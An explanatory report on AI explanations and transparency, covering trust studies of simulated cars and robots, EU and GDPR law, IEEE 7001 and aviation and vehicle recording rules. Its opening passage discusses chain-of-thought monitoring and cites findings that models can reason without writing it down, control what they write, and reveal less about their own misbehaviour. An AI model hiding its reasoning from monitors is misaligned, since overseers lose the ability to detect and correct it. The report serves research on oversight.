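A monitor can fail to find anything because a model may be able to do the work without writing it down, or may be able to control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was reassuring about the second possibility. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues, gave a worse outlook. It studied both abilities as proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. Models that had become better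 at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

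OpenAI's Astra, a released model, already fits this forecast. Its system card, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found, in its tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

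After an action, saved reasoning gives an investigator leads. If the agent wrote that it would deceive the nurse and then did so, the investigator has good evidence of what went wrong. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint changed a model's answer, and the model never mentions hints that had no effect. If it mentions 25% of the hints that do have an effect, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, then finding no mention of the hint lowers that probability only to 43%. For the best model in Young's test, which mentioned 89.9%, it would fall to about 9%.

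She can follow up a lead by deleting the suspicious sentence and letting the model continue from that point many times, much as Du and colleagues did. She needs the saved reasoning, the same version of the model, and a provider that lets the model resume partway through its reasoning. Customers can't run this test if the provider shows them only a summary of the reasoning.

She could instead ask the agent why it told the nurse that the delivery was cancelled. Its reply would be new text written after the event, and the agent may have no more to go on than the transcript, which she can read herself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models do not acknowledge the influence of reasoning they wrote down. The reasoning that the agent wrote at the time is better evidence than its later answer, though neither is certain to give the real reason.

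## Do explanations help people more before an action or after it?

A faithful explanation can come too late to act on. If the hospital robot's panel shows the reason for the turn only once the robot is in the side corridor, the porter can no longer keep the trolley out of its way, though he may know better what to expect next time. In much of the research on timing, people report how much they trusted a simulated car.

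### A car that explains itself early, late or not at all

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared early and late explanations directly in *Look who's talking now*. They put 32 people, with an average age of 27, in a Nissan surrounded by screens. The simulated car did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected things, such as changing lanes or taking a new route.

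On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"), and on a third, it explained each action within a second afterwards. On the fourth, the car explained what it was about to do, asked for approval ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?"), and didn't act if the driver refused.

After each drive, people rated their trust in the car on qualities such as competence and predictability. They also rated how well adjectives like "smart" and "dependable" described the car (the measure of preference), how anxious they had felt, and how much mental effort the drive had taken. At the end, they ranked the four drives by trust.

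The paper shows the average for each condition only in charts, but a later article gives enough detail to calculate them. *Drivers' Age and Automated Vehicle Explanations* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2021) reports averages by age group for 40 drivers. The 32 drivers under 55 match the earlier sample in average age, number of women and overall trust, so they are almost certainly the same people. The first two columns of figures below combine the averages of the two younger groups, weighted by group size. The last two columns come from an eight-person pilot reported in *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018).

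| Condition | Trust (1–7), 32 drivers | Anxiety (1–7), 32 drivers | Trust, pilot | Average trust rank, pilot (1 = most trusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.64 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Explanation before | 6.04 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanation after | 5.33 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Request for approval | 5.54 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

None of the pilot's differences were statistically significant. It was presented as the first results of a study still under way, so its eight participants may be among the 32, and the agreement between the two studies adds little evidence.

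Among 32 drivers, trust ratings differed between conditions (p = 0.008, meaning that differences this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the conditions had no effect). Trust was higher with early explanations than in any other condition. Having an explanation made no detectable difference overall, since the average for early and late explanations together did not differ significantly from the average with no explanation (p = 0.48).

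In the rankings, however, drivers placed the car that asked for approval about as high as the one that explained early and then acted, and both well above the other two. Du and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not measure what people mean by "trust". Drivers also thought the car that asked for approval was less intelligent than the one that explained early.

Drivers preferred early explanations to silence (p = 0.013) and to requests for approval (p = 0.031). The paper concludes that they also preferred early explanations to late ones, but it reports no significant pairwise difference in preference between the two. Anxiety (p = 0.67) and mental workload (p = 0.09) did not differ significantly between conditions. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites the experiment as evidence that early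 explanations reduce anxiety.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of an explanation's timing from the effect of the events being explained, a flaw the paper doesn't list among its limitations. Each condition had its own three events, the same for every driver. For example, a truck ahead stopped abruptly in the drive with late explanations, while the car slowed down behind an oversized vehicle in the drive with early ones. The researchers varied the order of the drives, but that doesn't remove the difference in events.

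The results also differed by age. Among drivers aged 25 to 54, trust was 5.96 with early explanations, 5.49 with none and 4.94 with late ones. Drivers under 25 trusted the car about as much with late explanations (5.99) as with none (5.88). The eight drivers over 55 trusted the car that asked for approval (6.00) about as much as the one that explained early (5.91). Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told Newman in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much", although drivers aged 25 to 54 trusted the car less with late explanations than with none.

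### Trust in a car that never made a mistake

Du and colleagues told their drivers beforehand that the car could drive safely on its own, and it did. The drivers couldn't take the wheel. The experiment could therefore measure how much people said they trusted the car, but not whether an explanation helped them decide when to trust it.

Trust is warranted when people rely on a system only as much as its reliability justifies. In this simulator, more trust always matched the car's reliability better. If the car had had a faulty scanner, the same calm voice might have raised trust just as much, leaving drivers worse off because they would have relied on the car too much.

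The explanations people prefer can also differ from those that keep them safest. *Information vs situation* describes an earlier experiment with a simulated car that braked automatically and announced this in advance. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). They drove most safely when the messages gave both the action and the reason, but these messages also made them feel worse. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang reports a similar result with 39 people in a simulator. They preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. In both cases, designers who relied on a questionnaire about trust or preference would have chosen the wrong design.

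### Later studies of timing

In *Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers' Trust*, three of the Michigan researchers, Robert, Du and Yang (2022), used online videos to test the same four conditions with 118 people. They found that culture affected trust only when the car gave an explanation. People from cultures that rely more on context to convey meaning trusted the car more, especially when it asked for permission. The best timing for young Americans may therefore not suit people from other cultures.

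More recent experiments test when a message is worth an interruption. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride in a simulated driverless car in virtual reality while watching the road or using a phone. On some rides the car spoke as soon as anything happened. On others it followed the researchers' plan for each situation, which was to speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing.

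The selective car seemed to interrupt much less (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale), and trust was practically the same (4.96 against 4.95). Delaying a message did little harm when the information stayed useful. Passengers on their phones found a message about a blocked drop-off point more appropriate 20 seconds late than immediately, and its usefulness did not differ significantly. But when a pedestrian crossed in plain view, people rated the usefulness of a message at 4.71 and of silence at 2.39. Some passengers wanted to know that the car had also seen the pedestrian.

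Such ratings can differ for reasons other than the timing of a message. In this study, both versions of the car gave the same message about an approaching emergency vehicle at the same moment, yet people rated it as more interrupting in the selective car (2.46 against 1.90, p = 0.036), perhaps because a voice is more noticeable on a quiet ride. A difference of this size makes the 0.4-point advantage of early explanations over silence in the Michigan experiment weaker evidence that explaining early helps.

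A message given before an action also has to leave people enough time to respond. *Timing Matters*, by Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025), concludes that about three seconds is enough for a simple cue. Its 17 participants played a game in which a word such as "Red" told them which coins to collect, and they took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word. Three seconds seems too short as a minimum, because some responses are slower than the average and most explanations are longer than one word. In a simpler task in the same study, people took 3.16 seconds on average just to press the down arrow when its colour came up. The ten seconds' notice on the hospital robot's panel is safer, at least if the porter is looking at it.

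All these cars behaved correctly, but *When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) tested 303 people with a biased and an unbiased AI system. According to Bairy and colleagues' summary, explanations beforehand helped people anticipate bias, explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened, and having both led to more accurate trust. This is the most direct support for giving explanations at both times. However, Chen and colleagues say they measured users' *perception* of how well their trust was calibrated, and people who trust a system too much may well believe they trust it the right amount.

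### What a teammate needs to know in real time

Car passengers mostly need reassurance, but someone who works alongside a machine has to act on what it is doing. Researchers start here from the idea of situation awareness, which human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next (quoted in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming*, 2022). For example, a porter sees a robot, understands that it is waiting for him to move, and expects it to stay put until he does.

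Jessie Chen and colleagues applied these three levels to what a machine should tell the person supervising it, in a model they call situation awareness-based agent transparency. The hospital robot's display could have covered all three:

| Level | What the person needs to know | What the robot could have displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "Delivering to ward 5 by the side corridor" |
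| 2 | Its reasoning | "Map shows main corridor blocked; this way takes 90 s instead of 200 s" |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | "Waiting for linen cart to reverse (58% sure it is a cart)" |

The third message would have helped the porter most. He could see that the "linen cart" had a patient on it, so he would have known at once that the robot was waiting because of a mistake and would not back out by itself. He could have pushed the robot aside. At level 1, the robot would have appeared to be making a normal delivery.

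Even level 1 can be useful, though. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested displays in vehicles on the road. Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their reported trust, feeling of safety and situation awareness without adding to their mental burden, even when the display gave no reasons.

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley argues that situation awareness depends on displays that are current and prospective, whereas explainable AI is mainly retrospective and builds people's mental models, their general picture of how a system works. The National Academies report makes the same distinction. It predicts that people in fast-moving situations will base their decisions on the display, while explanations will mostly improve the mental model they bring to the next situation.

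This division doesn't quite match the division into before and after an action. Like the message on the hospital robot's panel, "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead" comes after the decision but before the turn. It is an explanation by the National Academies' definition because it gives the reason for a decision, but it works as a display for the driver. A footnote in the report allows for this case. The Michigan result is therefore compatible with Endsley's view, but it doesn't show that reasons are useless in real time. The early message gave both a warning and a reason, and the experiment didn't test the warning alone.

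The National Academies report also gives the view of Miller (2021) that real-time explanations don't suit demanding military operations, because people have no attention to spare for checking on an AI system. They would instead have to learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand, or in a review afterwards. The report leaves the question to further research. The answer probably depends on the pace of the work, since a porter waiting in a corridor has time to read a line of text but an operator with three seconds to stop a vehicle doesn't.

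### Operators who could accept or reject a plan

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels on a task in which participants directed several unmanned vehicles on missions such as guarding a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intentions. The researchers could therefore count correct uses, when people accepted good advice, and correct rejections, when they turned down bad advice.

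| Information added to the display | Change in correct use | Change in correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Then also its uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

The National Academies report quotes these figures. If they are percentage points, showing the reasoning added about 0.9 good decisions per eight missions (5 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.12), and showing uncertainty added another 0.5. Showing uncertainty helped almost entirely by making people reject bad advice. The 58% on the robot's display would have helped the porter in the same way.

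Reported trust also rose with each level, and here the increase was at least partly warranted, since people became better at telling good plans from bad ones. This experiment gives the best evidence in this section that information before an action improves what people do. However, it did not compare information given before an action with information given after it, because operators saw everything before they chose. The agent's mistakes were also easier to notice than some others would be, because an operator who knew the commander's intentions could see what the agent's reasoning left out. If a neural network has misread a camera image, its stated reasoning may contain no such gap.

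### When an explanation makes a mistake more convincing

In other experiments, explanations have made people accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people received advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve the combined performance of person and machine. The National Academies report warns of the same effect, citing research on medical decision support, and adds that explanations can increase reliance even when they contain no new information.

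Whether this does harm depends on how often the robot is wrong. Suppose a dispatcher accepts or rejects the robot's proposed routes. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the good routes and 40% of the bad ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% and 60%. If 90 routes in 100 are good, her correct decisions rise from 78 to 85, although she accepts six bad routes instead of four. If only 60 are good, her correct decisions fall from 72 to 70. Explanations raise her accuracy by 10 percentage points on good routes and lower it by 20 on bad ones, so they increase her correct decisions only if more than two thirds of the routes are good. The hospital would also have to consider how much worse it is to accept a bad route than to reject a good one.

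An explanation given early enough can, in principle, help a user catch bad routes, but she has to read it critically. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports the unexpected finding that many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Early timing may also make a message more persuasive without making the advice any better. In *The effect of message framing and timing* (2020), participants found an AI system's suggestion more reasonable when the message came before the decision. They also accepted suggestions more readily when they had no information about the system's performance.

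### What a late explanation might do

An explanation given after a car swerves comes too late to help the driver with that swerve. Any benefit should show in how the driver treats the system the next time. The Michigan drivers rated the car after each short drive, but nobody tested whether they had learned to predict it. An earlier study by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, summarised by Du and colleagues, suggests a possible benefit. When a car explained afterwards why it had asked the driver to take over, trust didn't rise significantly, but people felt that they understood the system and its reasons better. Endsley would expect this effect, though the evidence for it is again self-reported.

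Explanations may also help repair trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

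| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell about equally in both groups right after the refusal, so measuring it only then would have missed the explanation's effect. By the end, players who had received the explanation trusted the robot significantly more than those who had not (p = 0.026). This recovery in trust was reasonable because the robot's reason was true and its choice was defensible, but the players couldn't see the person it was helping, so a false excuse might have worked equally well.

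The result is less solid than it looks in the table. On a longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size. The explanation was also more polite than "I'm busy" and implied that the robot would come later, so the reason it gave may not have been what mattered. The robot gave the explanation while refusing, so the experiment shows that an explanation's benefit can be delayed but doesn't test whether explaining later would help as much.

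Trust can also recover without an explanation. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) varied the level of risk and when a simulated car's automation failed, but did not test explanations. Trust dropped after the failure and then fully recovered. If a hospital explained an incident to its porters and found their trust restored a month later, it would need a comparison group, like the one Webb and colleagues had, to tell whether the explanation was responsible.

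A single session is too short to settle these questions. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) followed drivers over five sessions. Their trust tended to rise during a drive and fall slightly between drives, and it was significantly higher before the fourth drive than before the first. A failure in the fifth drive lowered it again. A one-hour experiment covers only the start of this process, but a porter may encounter the same robot every day for years.

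To find out how explanations given after the robot acts affect the porters, the hospital could explain every unexpected stop to the staff of one ward but not to those of another. A month later, it could show both groups new situations, including some in which the robot is about to make a mistake, and ask them what the robot will do and whether they would step in. Unlike a trust rating, their answers would show whether they had learned when to rely on the robot.

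## What do laws and technical standards require before and after a system acts?

The experiment on the two wards would be voluntary, and the hospital could choose to explain nothing to its porters. The law determines what the hospital must explain to them and what a lender must explain to an applicant. In the European Union, an applicant refused by an automated system can demand an explanation of the decision, but the patient whose trolley met the robot almost certainly cannot.

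A law can require a record, an understandable account, or someone to answer for what happened. Few laws require all three, and many duties that seem to require explanations actually require records.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

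| Duty | When it matters | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Before sale, with later updates | A record for the authorities |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Made during use, read afterwards | A record |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Before use | An understandable account for the deployer |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Designed before use, exercised during it | A person who can intervene |
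| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | After the decision | An understandable account for the person affected |

The technical documentation covers design choices, training data and test results, among other things. The provider has to keep it for ten years so that authorities can inspect it, but the Act gives a refused applicant no right to read it.

Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has substantially changed, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 does not require the logs to help explain a decision to the person it affected.

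The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Other providers must work out for themselves which events are relevant. Suppose a lender's log shows which version of the model ran, when, and whether the inputs were in the expected range. That might well satisfy Article 12, but the lender might still be unable to reconstruct why it refused a particular applicant. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is much longer than the hospital robot would need but may be too short for a discrimination claim.

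Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and explain how the deployer can collect and interpret the logs. The overall standard is that the system should be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the Act does not define "sufficiently".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the system be designed so people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Human oversight gives little protection unless the person is paying attention, as the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe, who could have stopped it, was not.

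Of these provisions, only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected, who can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III uses but not Annex I products.

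The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act would help April, whom the manager Herbert rejected based on a biased system's ranking. EU data protection law mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, but Article 86 also applies when a person decides on the basis of the machine's output. However, the explanation has to come from Herbert's company, which may not know that the system relied on her postcode. The company could tell her in good faith that she was rejected for lack of experience.

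### What the 2026 amendments changed

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a week before that date, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 to 14 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
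| Articles 11 to 14 for Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments don't change the dates of duties they don't specifically address, which should include Article 86. People have therefore formally had a right to an explanation since August, more than a year before the systems concerned have to keep logs.

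It is doubtful that anyone can use that right yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are in the postponed part. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of systems already on the market when that part takes effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. If courts read this literally, a lender's current scoring system is outside Article 86 today and may stay outside for years. They could instead infer from Article 86's unchanged date that legislators meant it to have some effect.

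The exemption also lets a company keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if it sold at least one identical unit before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The amendments weakened the duty on AI literacy, which directly concerns understanding. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

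Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to the hospital's delivery robot, because the amendments moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. These will cover AI that serves as a safety component, newly defined as AI that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The software that stops the robot before it hits somebody probably qualifies, but the route planner that sent it into the side corridor may not, because the amendments' preamble excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as efficiency.

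The requirements the Commission must carry over include logging and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the AI Act's separate duties for deployers. A provider has to keep only the logs it controls. If the robot's log stays on a machine the hospital owns, these rules might not require either the supplier or the hospital to preserve it.

### Does data protection law give a right to an explanation?

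Even before the AI Act applies, the loan applicant can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR does not create a right to have a particular decision explained. It mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the binding text, so Wachter and colleagues inferred that its omission was deliberate.

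The other possible basis was Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, its significance and its "envisaged consequences". Articles 13 and 14 generally require organisations to provide this around the time they obtain the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 lets people request it at any time, including after a decision. But Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged" refers to the future, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that it too covered only how the system works in general. They called this a "right to be informed".

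Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. Information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and at a minimum it should enable her to exercise her other rights. An applicant who knows only that the lender considers income and missed payments can hardly contest a refusal, because she can't tell whether the lender got her missed payments wrong.

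They also rejected the sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because a complete description of a system can be enough to work out its decisions, as with the published credit rule. Lenders rarely disclose that much, which weakens this argument in practice but doesn't affect the argument from the purpose of the information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this decision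 didn't know what the company should hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. It might be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

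The ruling supports Selbst and Powles on the main point. After a decision, a customer can ask how the company reached it, including what it "actually applied" to their data. The Court based this on Article 15 and did not need to treat Recital 71 as binding. It also treated intelligibility as a separate requirement from traceability, since an expert might be able to retrace the calculation from a copy of the algorithm that the customer could not understand.

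In a later paper on counterfactuals with Chris Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed the kind of explanation the Court suggested. The ruling leaves a lender considerable freedom to choose which counterfactual to give, so the lender could mention either the applicant's income or her missed payment, whichever suits it.

A company that claims that information is a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that normally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is fairer to customers than a blanket exception, though it could mean a long dispute over a €10 contract.

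### IEEE 7001 and the hospital vacuum cleaner

Courts decide whether an explanation was good enough after someone complains, but engineers need to know what to build before then. The IEEE 7001-2021 standard, which Winfield and colleagues describe in its draft form, P7001, is meant to let assessors check transparency. Its definition of transparency requires information to be honest and meaningful to the recipient.

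The draft distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a transparency level from 0 (none) to 5 for each group. In a shortened version for robots, the levels for users and investigators are as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings and can play them back |
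| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

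Unlike the investigators' levels, where a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3, the users' levels are not cumulative. A robot that answers hypothetical questions can reach level 4 for users even if it cannot explain anything it has done, so someone who sees only the number might assume that it does both.

In the log of the delivery robot's turn, the columns for what the robot sensed and did would belong to level 2, its choices to level 3 and its reasons to level 4.

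Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional hospital cleaning robot from nextVac, which already makes home vacuum cleaners. After visiting hospitals and talking to staff, the company chooses a level of transparency for each group.

| Group | Level | What nextVac has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | A robot that is obviously a machine, lights and sounds that indicate what it is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
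| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and its validation, and a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, a process of ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three |

The company also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides that users don't need to question the robot because it has few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds. It decides not to log the robot's reasons on similar grounds, and because the robot doesn't learn. Justifying these omissions is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because if the company later adds a neural network to recognise obstacles, an engineer can look up the old justification and see that it no longer holds.

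The specification has two difficulties that the paper doesn't discuss. First, a level 3 log must also meet level 1, so investigators must be able to play back the scene around the robot. But nextVac promises to record no personal data. A camera in a hospital corridor would break that promise, so the robot would need something like a laser scanner that records shapes but not faces. Second, level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, and the paper notes that none yet existed for robots in general. When the paper appeared, nextVac might therefore have been unable to build what it had specified.

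A hospital should ask for more from the delivery robot. The robot relies on a neural network, chooses between routes and negotiates with people in corridors, so investigators would need level 4. The porter would benefit from level 3 or 4 for users. The patient on the trolley counts as a bystander, and the bystander levels that Winfield and colleagues describe concern identification, warnings and data collection, so the patient would not learn from them why the robot was in the way.

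An assessor mostly checks whether a feature is present. A robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" has reached level 3, which was beyond the state of the art in 2021. A manufacturer can now connect a language model to the robot and get a fluent answer to any question. The draft's definition excludes false information, so an invented answer shouldn't count, but the levels include no test of whether answers are faithful. A manufacturer can also comply by reaching level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn against calling a system simply "compliant" and want its level for each group stated.

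### Aviation

Guidance for aircraft is more detailed about what the recordings should make possible. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, separates two kinds of explainability in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Operational explainability is for people who use a system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. "Development and post-operations" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.

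EASA groups the periods before and after a flight together because both involve experts who can study the system at length. Pilots have to understand an explanation while flying, so EASA expects designers to weigh how much detail pilots need against the mental effort of taking it in.

The applicant (the company seeking approval) must decide what operational explanation each relevant output needs. The explanation must be clear and unambiguous, and it must let pilots judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might include the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the sources of its data and any trade-off between safety and cost. If the system recommends diverting to another airport, for example, the explanation could show that the recommendation is based on a weather report rather than the aircraft's own radar, which a pilot might have reason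 to trust more.

The recording objective, EXP-09, requires the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after operations, how the system behaved and interacted with its users. EASA distinguishes three uses for the data. Airlines use it to monitor whether they are using the system safely, designers use it to check for departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators use it to reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Only the last use requires a recorder that can survive a crash.

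The data for investigators should let them put the system's inputs and outputs in order, identify unexpected behaviour, and find out when cooperation between the user and the system broke down. This may require recordings of voices or pictures of what someone did at a workstation. In the crash in Katy, Texas, the crucial fact was that the driver's foot was on the accelerator, and EASA's objective would cover the equivalent action in a cockpit. The general purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act don't mention the user's actions.

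For EXP-09, EASA considers only official safety investigations, which exist to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or responsibility to individuals. This is sensible because pilots who fear punishment may be less willing to report mistakes. However, a detailed record and a good explanation therefore don't by themselves provide the accountability that explicability requires, which has to come from other proceedings.

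EASA expects the need for operational explanations to vary with how work is divided between people and the system. A system that only highlights nearby aircraft needs no more explanation than existing displays. One that recommends a route must explain enough for the pilot to decide, and one that flies with occasional human intervention must explain enough for somebody to override it. A fully autonomous aircraft needs no operational explanations because it has no user. The guidance for engineers and investigators applies at every level, so transparency depends more on certification and records as people leave the cockpit.

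These are still largely proposals. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which EU aviation rules have to take into account. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of the rulemaking. In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until August 12 (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference, EASA still listed both documents as proposals.

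### Road vehicles

Regulators of road vehicles have specified two kinds of recorder, with timing requirements down to fractions of a second. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. A data storage system for automated driving records when the automation was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has required this second kind since 2021 so that investigators can establish whether the person or the system was driving.

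On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. These requirements provide transparency to the approving authority before the system acts, but passengers need not see any of this material. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that the Forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use a different treaty, and 92 related amendments to existing rules.

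The new regulation, No. 185, also deals with recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier proposal to amend the draft would have required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event until seven seconds after it, but delegates changed the recording specifications again before adopting the final text. The proposed period would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, where the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact.

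A precise recording period is useful only if something triggers the recording. Under UN Regulation No. 160, which covers recorders in cars, one trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds. If a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 63 kilometres per hour, about the speed of Uber's car, hits a person and a bicycle that together weigh 90 kilograms, it slows by only 63 × 90/2,090, or about 2.7 kilometres per hour, even if it carries them along. The regulation has other triggers, such as the release of an airbag or of a device that protects pedestrians, but a car without such a device could kill somebody without its recorder saving any data.

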